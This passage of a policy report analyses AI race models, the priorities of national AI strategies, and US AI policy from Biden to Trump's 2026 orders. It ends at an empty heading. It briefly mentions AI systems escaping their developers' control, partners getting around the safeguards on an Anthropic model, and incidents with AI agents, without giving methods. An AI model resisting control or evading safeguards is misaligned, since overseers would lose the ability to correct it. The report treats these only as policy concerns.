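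The models also count only the racers' own losses. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every racer gets 0 if a disaster happens, but the model leaves out harm to anyone else. Gan likewise leaves out losses beyond the laboratories, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find restraint easier if they took account of losses to society. A government answers to its own citizens, so on this ground it should accept less risk than a company would. But it may still ignore harm to foreigners, and it may mind losing to a rival state far more than a company minds losing to a competitor. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

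Finally, the models generally assume that precautions slow development. Some do, such as months of testing before a release. But a system that reliably does what its users want is also a better product or weapon, so governments and companies have reasons to fund some safety work even in a race.

### Does giving up regulation buy security?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that governments are wrong to expect that dropping safeguards to move faster will make them more secure. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice". It rests on the belief that every extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri does not dispute that AI raises real security problems, and judges the policy by whether it solves them.

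Sacrificing safety for a technological lead makes sense only if the lead lasts. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and concludes that an advantage that disappears so quickly does not justify a permanent loss of safety. These figures date from early 2025, but the success of Kimi K3 in July 2026 also suggests that leads are short-lived. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of the race would answer that even a short lead could be decisive once AI does most of the research.

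The argument also depends on rules slowing developers down a good deal. Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and notes that environmental standards did not destroy the car industry. Research on environmental regulation tends to find small effects on competitiveness. The comparison works fairly well for rules on disclosure or liability, but less well for a rule that could hold back a finished model for six months, because such a rule is meant to cause delay.

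Abiri's remaining objection is that speed without safeguards makes a country less secure. In the near term, deregulation removes protection against cyberattacks and AI-generated misinformation, and later against biological weapons. In the long term, states would rush to deploy AGI that they cannot control. This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI spreads within months, because if it does, American rules for American developers will not stop an attacker from downloading a capable Chinese model. Some of the safeguards Abiri lists, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, work whichever model the attacker uses, and the case for keeping them is very strong. Limits that only one country places on its developers are harder to defend on security grounds alone, though they would still make accidents by its own companies less likely.

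### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argued in October 2026 that a race to AGI would expose the United States to a "triple risk". The United States might lose the race, since at most one country can win. It might also provoke a war, and everyone might lose control of the systems the race produced.

The formal models mostly leave out the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up military automation, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis and might tempt a country falling behind to automate nuclear decisions. Nobody can count AI capability the way inspectors count missiles and aircraft, so two countries might each believe they would win a war. A country might also attack because it feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence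 could easily overcome the countermeasures available to a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues reply that even groundless fears can make states quick to attack.

A lead large enough to remove the risk of an accident could increase the risk of war, because a rival that expects to be permanently in the leader's power has the most reason to use force while it still can. This complicates the basic model, in which a long lead is the safest situation because the leader can take every precaution without falling behind.

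### The case for staying ahead

Many people who favour racing accept that AI is dangerous but think that restraint by one side would be worse, because a less careful rival would take the lead and everyone would then depend on that rival's precautions. The basic model partly supports this view. With enmity at 0.4, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can be completely safe, but if a new rule halved that lead, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 50%. Gan's model also partly supports it, since restraint by a single laboratory achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

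A large lead can also give a country time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner argued, and the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model does pause when the danger is great enough. But a lead helps in this way only if the leader recognises the danger and then stops. That may be difficult for a government that has spent years telling its public that any delay means defeat.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a further objection using a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, an actor is safe as long as the capability it has reached stays below the level it knows how to handle. Safety research raises that level, and restraint keeps capability beneath it. A country that races gives up restraint, so it must rely on safety research alone and has less time to do it. Researchers also increasingly use AI systems for safety work, and a race leaves less time to use each generation before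 a more dangerous one replaces it.

I would expect both sides to agree on most of this and to disagree about whether racing widens the lead.

If both countries speed up equally, the gap between them stays the same and both have less time for safety work. If China is not sprinting, as the evidence so far suggests, the United States could lengthen its lead by going faster, at least until China reacted. It could also slow down somewhat and stay ahead. Withholding chips from a rival widens a lead without reducing the leader's time for safety work, which gives people who worry about loss of control a reason to support export controls. The models cannot be used to determine whether Chinese developers would be less careful, because that depends on China's rules and how it enforces them.

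### Evidence from history and from experts

The best-documented case of a government accepting a risk of this kind is the Manhattan Project. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and urged the American government to delay for more calculations and tests. The scientists showed that this was improbable, but some worried until the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the government's haste partly to its uncertainty about Germany's progress. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Germany surrendered in May 1945 and the test took place in July.

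Emery-Xu and colleagues give a similar account of the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The United States went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965. In both cases the effort outlasted the threat that had justified it. But the researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, and the missile case is better evidence about the speed and size of a buildup than about precautions against accidents.

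For AI, the most systematic source is a survey of expert opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to assess 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study, in which participants could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. "Competitive dynamics" tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest severity score, 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts estimated a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and about 7% if they adopted "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures.

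In this study, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but also more than $100 billion in financial losses, which is a much lower bar. The experts scored only the risks within their own expertise. When each panelist named their three greatest concerns, competitive dynamics did not make the overall top five. Saeri and colleagues also left "pragmatic" countermeasures largely undefined, so the experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

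A bigger problem with using the study as evidence about racing is that its definition of the risk described competition between developers or states as "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". The experts therefore estimated how bad the results would be, and were not asked whether competition has this effect or whether it affects governments as much as companies. Expert judgement would not be evidence of causation in any case. To show causation, researchers would need to compare what governments demanded of developers before and after they came to see a rival as close behind, and separate the effect from everything else that changed at the time, such as a new party in power.

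## What do national AI strategies put first when their texts are measured?

Economic growth and research come first in almost every set of national AI strategies that researchers have measured. Promises of ethical AI are nearly as common. Concern about safety is much harder to find in the results, partly because most of the studies did not measure it separately.

### How a strategy becomes data

Faveri and Bhasin included only documents that were entirely about AI and covered a whole country, which ruled out general digital strategies and plans for a single ministry. They then dropped strategies that they could not obtain or that were not in English, which left 74 national documents. They counted updated versions separately, so a country that rewrote its strategy counts more than once.

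Faveri and Bhasin built their codebook, a list of themes to look for, from the strategies, adding a theme whenever they noticed a pattern. They then reread each document, copied out the text that supported each theme, and entered 1 if the theme was present and 0 if it was absent.

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 for identifying the parts of a strategy, which is respectable. Kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two people who code the same documents independently. It equals (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the share of decisions on which they agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. For example, if they agree on 89% of decisions and chance would produce 50%, kappa is 0.78. Coders can agree closely while applying a poor codebook, so a high kappa shows only that they were consistent.

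*AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of the Gulf monarchies, combined hand coding with a computer formula that gives more weight to words that are frequent in one document and rare in the others. A word that every government uses gets almost no weight, so the formula is better for finding what is unusual about a strategy than what its writers put first.

Language models can classify texts by meaning. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify more than 950 documents. Researchers at MIT warn that the classifications tend to overstate how well a document covers a risk, and that most of the documents come from the American federal government.

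Once each strategy has a set of scores, a program can group the countries whose scores are most alike. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, did this with six attributes, such as data management, each rated high, medium or low. The groups depend heavily on which attributes are used, so if safety is not one of them, two countries in the same group can have completely different safety policies.

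Coding can also hide the relation between two themes. Suppose a government writes, "We will test advanced AI systems thoroughly, so that our companies can sell them around the world." A coder who counts any mention of a theme enters 1 for growth and 1 for safety. If the government instead writes, "We will hold back any system that fails a safety test, even if our exporters lose sales," the coder enters the same scores, even though safety is a means to growth in the first sentence and overrides it in the second.

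### Growth, research and ethical language

Azin and Zandhessami coded national AI strategies for twelve objectives. Economic competitiveness appeared in 95% of the strategies and scientific leadership in 90%. Ethical AI came third at 85%, while national security appeared in only 45%. Competitiveness and science were also at the centre of a network of objectives that occur together. This adds little to the percentages, because an objective found in 95% of strategies will occur alongside nearly every other objective.

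Their measure of intensity is more informative. It reflects how prominent an objective is in the text, how specific the plans for it are, and whether it has resources attached. Competitiveness and science scored high, but ethics often scored low despite being so common. Azin and Zandhessami suspect "ethics washing", meaning that governments state principles without a way to carry them out.

I would not rely heavily on the exact figures. Azin and Zandhessami give their sample size only as "15-20" strategies. They describe trends up to 2025, but the documents they list date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

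Faveri and Bhasin found a similar pattern in a larger and more recent set. Of the 74 strategies they studied, 71 supported national research and 68 called for ethical use of AI. Building national capacity was a goal in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59, but human rights was a goal in only 23 and national security in 15. The figure for security may be low because governments often deal with it in separate defence documents.

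The 59 would-be leaders show how common competitive framing is, but they are poor evidence that strategies frame AI as a race. Kenya, for example, wants to be Africa's leading AI hub, an aim with no end point. *Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) compared 25 countries and found that only a minority explicitly wanted to lead on standards and hardware, while most deferred to existing international standards.

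Faveri and Bhasin's codebook includes safety only within broader themes. "Ensure Safety and Security" comes under human-centred AI, "Safe and Responsible AI" comes under ethical use, and loss of control has no code. Since the codes came from the strategies, the absence of that code suggests that few governments wrote much about loss of control. The evidence is weak, because a coder could have filed a passage about it under ethics.

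Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with regional ones. African governments stayed closest to their regional text, perhaps because those with few AI specialists used the African Union's strategy as a template. EU governments matched the European Commission on growth and regulation, but wrote less about diversity and inclusion and more about human rights and national security. The Nordic and Baltic countries shared ethical commitments with their regional strategy but often differed from it on practical goals.

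Faveri and Bhasin say the convergence across all countries accelerated after 2020. The acceleration is less certain, because they plotted raw counts even though the number of strategies per year ranged from 3 to 18, and they acknowledge that this can mislead.

### Four clusters that cut across alliances

In their 2026 LSE Business Review article *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers tested a division commentators often make between an American model based on innovation, a European one based on regulation and a Chinese one led by the state. They scored the latest strategies of 56 countries on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate, and found four clusters.

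| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (ethics and regulation) | France, Germany, Canada, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (climate and data) | United States, Britain, Italy, Sweden, Brazil, Ethiopia |
| Balanced (economic and public) | China, India, Japan, Singapore, Estonia |
| Low-salience (ethics and regulation) | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

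The strategies in the last group cover all eight themes only lightly. Antoine and Chalmers conclude that the three models are a poor guide to what governments write, and the table supports this. They also think the models will mislead anyone trying to predict regulation, but the strategy texts may not predict it any better. Sweden and Germany are in different clusters, yet the EU's AI Act binds companies in both countries. A government whose rules come largely from the EU has less reason to discuss them in its own strategy.

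Antoine and Chalmers also calculated the balance of language about ethics and regulation against language about growth and innovation. A government that kept every word on ethics and added a long chapter on growth would move towards growth on this scale, so the scale can't be used to distinguish adding one concern from abandoning another.

### African strategies: development everywhere, safety in places

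Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, rated attention to safety separately from tone and emphasis on development. They read in full the strategies of 13 African countries and the African Union, along with 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026, and rated each text on all three. For the strategies, they also rated how specific the plans for institutions, monitoring and enforcement were. They considered using a computer to sort the texts, but decided the texts were too few and too varied in length, type and language.

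Iluobe and Selvan rated all 14 strategies high on development. Nigeria links AI to its ambition of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be a hub for the continent. Safety ratings varied much more, from high for Morocco and Nigeria to low for Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia. For nine countries and the African Union, Iluobe and Selvan rated both the strategy and the public statements.

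| | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low |
| Zambia | Low | Low |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |

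Four of the nine countries gave safety less attention in public statements than in their strategies, and only South Africa gave it more. The gap was widest in Ethiopia, whose prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". From its strategy alone, Ethiopia's government would seem to be one of the more cautious.

Iluobe and Selvan divide safety into two kinds. "Proximate" safety covers present harms such as disinformation, surveillance, biased algorithms and cybercrime. "Structural" safety covers longer-term dangers, including the concentration of power, weaker democratic oversight and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people. African governments wrote overwhelmingly about proximate safety. Kenya discussed lost jobs and the power of technology platforms, and Nigeria included a formal framework for assessing risk. Much of this falls outside AI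 safety in the narrow sense, so even a high rating does not mean a government has said much about frontier AI.

### Neglect or a reasonable ranking?

The main defence of these governments is that AI safety is a luxury for countries that have not yet met basic needs. A government short of doctors and power stations has little time for uncertain or distant dangers. The businessman Tony Elumelu has gone further, arguing that Africa should not even discuss AI while people lack electricity.

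Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this defence but reply that many of the risks are already present. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions. They also argue that the trade-off between safety and opportunity is largely artificial, and that technology companies influence which problems governments take seriously. Waiting also has a drawback, since infrastructure and rules are hard to change once they are in place.

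The example from Kenya is a strong argument for dealing with present harms, which African governments already discuss most, but a weaker one for spending scarce money on loss of control. Africa produces less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and large language models, so a law passed in Zambia would have almost no effect on how the leading laboratories train their models. It seems reasonable for most African countries to give frontier risks a low priority in their domestic budgets.

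Leaving safety out altogether is harder to defend, because some useful measures are fairly cheap. Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere do not work reliably in African settings, partly because of the continent's many languages. Foreign laboratories have little commercial reason to fix that problem, so African governments would benefit from working on it together.

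### How the G7 changed its language

The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large, rich democracies, has published statements on AI almost every year since 2016, so changes in its position can be traced. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), a Lawfare article, describes a shift from enthusiasm to caution and back to enthusiasm. In 2017, G7 ministers wrote that AI could "bring immense benefits". In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. Ministers still gave risks and benefits similar weight in 2024.

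In June 2025 the leaders issued a Statement on AI for Prosperity in which the word "safety" does not appear. Kraus also found almost nothing in it about malfunction or misuse. The leaders were mainly worried about strain on power grids and about some people missing out on the technology.

The comparison exaggerates the change somewhat, because a code of conduct for developers is bound to discuss risks more, and benefits less, than a statement on prosperity. Every member must also agree to a G7 statement, so a new US government can change the wording even if the other six governments' views stay the same.

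Kraus regards the Trump administration as the main cause, along with rivalry with China, industry lobbying and growing evidence that AI is useful and profitable. But France had turned against strict rules for general-purpose models by late 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office. Kraus also lists work that continued, such as joint testing by several safety institutes, though he considers it increasingly an exception.

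### Do the texts show competition displacing safety?

Of the evidence in these studies, the G7 statements come closest to showing that concern about competition displaced safety, because they record a change over time. But that concern grew at the same time as several other possible causes of the change. Most of the other studies compare countries rather than follow the same government from one strategy to the next.

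The African ratings give some reason to doubt that an emphasis on growth alone leads governments to neglect safety. Development rated high in every strategy, so it cannot explain why safety rated high in Nigeria's and low in Senegal's. Faveri and Bhasin also observe that governments updating their strategies have given more weight to safety frameworks as well as to computing power and control over data.

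What officials write also depends on whom they want to persuade. For *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026) analysed 22 European strategies and observed three drafting committees over six months. They found that officials wrote for the general public as well as for policymakers, and deliberately combined fear with hope to create urgency. Officials may therefore warn about dangerous AI partly to win support for the investment plan that follows.

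Strategies also go out of date, and governments publish other documents alongside them. Antoine and Chalmers placed the United States in the growth cluster based on its July 2025 action plan, but say its March 2026 legislative recommendations would have put it in a different cluster. The Arab Monetary Fund (2026) combined an analysis of Arab strategies with a measure of each country's capacity to carry them out. This helps identify promises a government cannot keep, but a government with plenty of capacity can still cut a safety programme without changing the text of its strategy.

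## How has the United States weighed winning against safety?

Under President Joe Biden, the United States tried both to hold back Chinese AI and to make American AI safer. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, cancelled Biden's main safety measure on his first day and made winning the stated aim of AI policy. By late 2026 his administration was building its own system for testing frontier AI, but companies could decline to take part.

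### How Biden combined the two aims

The chip controls came first, in October 2022, when the Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and told exporters to expect refusals. Officials gave mainly military reasons, such as China's use of supercomputers to design weapons. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals was no longer enough in fields such as advanced chips, where the United States now needed "as large of a lead as possible".

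A year later Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. The order required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to tell the government about the training, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. No known model had used that many calculations at the time. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data, because officials feared such models could help someone design a pathogen.

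In November 2023 the administration also announced a US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute could test a model only if the developer agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with it in August 2024.

Both policies depended on computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, so the government could limit who built one by controlling access to chips, and could use the amount of computation to decide who had to report. Biden's officials also wanted both policies for a strategic reason: a long lead over China would leave time for testing, and models that had passed tests would be easier to use in the armed forces and sell to allies. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, Biden told agencies to adopt AI faster and made the safety institute their main point of contact with developers for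 voluntary testing.

Winning and safety conflicted less than they might have under Biden because he required little of American developers. Companies had to file reports, but they did not need permission to train or release models. Biden never proposed a rule delaying models for months, a step that would have forced a choice between safety and keeping the American lead.

The arrangement was also fragile, because a president can revoke an executive order at any time. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it, and Congress did not turn the reporting duty into law.

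### The reversal of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed another, which made American "dominance" in AI the goal and called for an action plan. At a summit in Paris in February, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also argued that strict rules would "unfairly benefit incumbents", since large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than new ones.

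In June the Commerce Department renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that for too long people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". He told the centre to test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for hidden dangers in foreign AI systems, and to defend American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

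Defending American companies was a new kind of task for a testing body. Testing for weapons risks largely continued the institute's earlier work, and it kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic. The loss of the reporting duty therefore mattered more than the new name. Developers above the threshold had to share their safety results until January 2025, when sharing became voluntary.

### What the Action Plan kept

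The White House opened its July 2025 Action Plan by declaring a race for dominance, and followed this with recommendations headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". The plan includes more safety measures than its opening would suggest, but they appear later.

The plan assigned CAISI to work with developers to test whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The White House reasoned that because America leads, the risks in its own models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will soon possess. This gives even an official who cares only about beating China a reason to test American models. But the argument applies best to capabilities an enemy could use, and less to testing whether a model might resist its developers' control.

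The plan does treat control as a research problem. In the text archived by AGORA, it acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". It recommends a research programme on control, resistance to attack, and interpretability, which is the study of why a model produces a particular output. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, would lead the programme. The plan also recommends a hackathon in which academics would attack AI systems and report the weaknesses.

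The plan's strictest safety measure would require every institution with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen both the order and the customer. The White House asked for enforcement "rather than relying on voluntary attestation" but made no comparable demand of AI developers.

The plan also encouraged open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The White House gave good reasons, such as helping researchers and companies that cannot send confidential data to an outside supplier. But nobody can recall an open model if a later test finds that it helps with weapons, and the plan let developers decide whether to release one.

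Some specialists in AI risk welcomed these parts of the plan. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought each of the interpretability measures was likely to be useful for frontier security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump’s AI Plan* compared the proposed evaluations to the Food and Drug Administration's approvals of medicines. That comparison is too generous, because a drug company needs the agency's approval before it can sell a medicine, while an AI company can release a model that has done badly in CAISI's tests.

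The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) tracked progress on the plan's 103 recommendations. By 27 August 2026, agencies had finished seven and partly carried out 54, and nine more were in progress. Progress on the remaining 33 could not be verified from public records, though some of that work may be secret.

Testing was among the more successful parts. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and worked with its British counterpart on a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3. All three models are Chinese, so the published work helps the United States judge a competitor at least as much as monitor its own developers. Tests of American models may have taken place in private. The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the results. On biosecurity, the auditors found neither the new enforcement mechanism nor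 the proposed system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers.

### From withholding chips to selling them

In its last days the Biden administration extended chip controls to most of the world. Under its "AI diffusion" rule of January 2025, close allies could buy chips freely, rivals could buy almost none, and everyone else faced a cap. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May, before companies had to comply.

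Trump's officials thought caps would push the countries in the middle towards Chinese suppliers. The White House's Action Plan called a failure to meet foreign demand for American AI "an unforced error". Trump signed an order to promote exports of the whole American AI stack the day the plan was released. Results have been slow. According to the Wilson Center, the Commerce Department had received 78 applications by late August 2026 but had not named any priority packages, and there was no public record of government financing for one. Diplomacy moved faster, and 35 countries signed an American-led statement on AI opportunity in June.

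The Action Plan called for selling to allies and denying chips to China, which are compatible goals. It proposed using location checks on chips to catch smugglers and extending export controls to the components of chipmaking machines. Officials in the administration disagreed about whether to sell to China as well.

In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip that the company had designed to stay within Biden's limits. By August it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government.

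These payments are hard to justify as security policy. A 25% fee does not make it safer to sell a chip that would give the Chinese armed forces a dangerous capability, and there is little reason to control a chip that would not. The arrangement makes more sense as trade policy, or if sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers, as Sriram Krishnan and David Sacks have argued.

Many members of Congress disagreed. One proposal, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. The Wilson Center reports that the administration has still made no major revision to Biden's controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, so Trump's policy towards China has consisted largely of exceptions to the rules he inherited.

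### State laws and the race

With no federal law on frontier AI, states passed their own. California's law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York followed with a similar law. The White House had already tried to stop such laws through Congress, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

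Trump then used the powers he had. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order of 11 December, he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies could win only if they were free of "cumbersome regulation". A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so he told federal agencies to put pressure on the states in other ways:

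- The Justice Department would set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money.
- Other agencies would consider making their grants depend on a state's agreement not to enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.

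Trump gave three reasons for the order: fifty different sets of rules are a burden, especially for start-ups; some states were forcing "ideological bias" into models; and some state laws reached beyond the state's borders. His example of ideological bias was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. None of these reasons is an objection to testing models for catastrophic risk. But Trump also told the Commerce Department to identify laws that might force developers to "disclose or report information" in violation of the Constitution, and an unsympathetic lawyer could apply that description to a safety reporting law like California's.

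The Justice Department created the task force in January 2026. The department then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against the Colorado law, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). That law deals with discrimination, so the case does not directly threaten the state laws on frontier safety.

In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* set out what the administration wanted from Congress. It has detailed sections on children, creators, free speech and workers, and it asks Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, but they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", and they could not penalise a developer when someone else used its model to break the law. The framework is not legally binding, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment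 on national AI legislation* explains.

The framework's only recommendation on frontier AI is that national security agencies should have the technical skill to understand the most advanced models and should make plans to deal with any concerns, partly by consulting developers. If Congress adopted the whole framework, states could no longer require frontier developers to test their models, and no federal law would require it either.

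The administration has a fair argument that one state should not set the rules for a national industry. But that is a reason to replace state safety laws with a federal one, and the framework proposes to remove them without a replacement. The concern for start-ups is also weak here, because the main duties in California's frontier law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

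### Testing frontier models by consent

By spring 2026 the administration was preparing an order on frontier models themselves, as AI systems became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the ceremony. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), he rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks, who had by then left his post as White House AI adviser, raised concerns. binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, quotes Trump as not wanting to "get in the way of that lead".

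Trump signed a weaker version of the executive order in private on 2 June. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the government's time for review was cut from 90 days to 30. The Next Web describes the testing in the earlier draft as mandatory, which would mean the order was weakened even more.

Under the final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic spying and for protecting military networks, develops secret tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. The agency's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with "trusted partners". The government helps choose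 these partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The general public may therefore have to wait longer than 30 days.

Trump added a clause stating that nothing in this process authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. His order covers a narrower danger than Biden's and requests something more useful, but compliance is voluntary.

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
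|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with a very large amount of computation | Those with strong hacking abilities in secret tests |
| What the government receives | Reports, including safety test results | Access to the model itself |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| Main agencies | Commerce Department | NSA, Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency |

Access to a model lets the government check a developer's claims, which it can't do with a report alone. The definition of a covered model also looks better suited to the danger, since a model trained with modest resources may still be very good at hacking. However, the order leaves out biological weapons and loss of control, so it is a clear example of redefining safety as security.

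Commentators read the order differently. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, saw a large change. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it the administration's "first direct engagement" with testing frontier models before release, and pointed out that a voluntary programme can still create substantial institutions. "First" is a little strong, because CAISI, a small centre in the Commerce Department, already had agreements with developers. But the NSA has more money and hacking expertise than CAISI, and a company may not want to refuse it.

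The same month, the administration showed that it would sometimes use compulsion. After partners of Anthropic found ways to get around the safeguards on its newest model, the government imposed a temporary export control that limited access for non-Americans. The Wilson Center's account gives no sign that Americans lost access. Only weeks earlier, Trump had ruled out licensing the release of AI models. Export law let officials act quickly against foreign use, but it does nothing about accidents or criminals at home.

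### Autumn 2026

In September, President Trump sounded less worried about AI than his own officials. He said that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax". The opinion article *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with Xi Jinping's more cautious position.

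On 29 September Trump hosted the heads of AI companies at the White House and signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with his preferred "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Researchers normally use that term for AI far beyond human ability, so the change will make American documents harder to compare with anyone else's. The companies signed a voluntary safety accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them at the event.

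Five days later Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibilities. Trump wrote that it would "ensure that America continues to lead the World", according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) indicates that its job was also to limit regulation. The task force can still recommend rules, but that instruction gives it a reason to recommend few.

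The 120 days began on 15 October, when the task force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter, so its report is due around 12 February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, describes a sterner tone towards the companies than Trump had used in September. After a series of incidents with AI agents, the task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches and jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards).

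The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which is closer to the problem of loss of control than anything in the June order. At the meeting, the members did not discuss new laws or rules, or name a penalty for companies that fail to disclose an incident. They were in effect asking for some of the disclosure that Biden had required, though they mainly want to hear about incidents afterwards, whereas Biden wanted test results before anything went wrong.

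In November, Trump spoke both for and against constraints on AI. Early in the month, Reuters reported, he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two statements are consistent if guardrails are measures that companies agree to, which is how his administration has used the idea since June.

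### Rival bills in Congress

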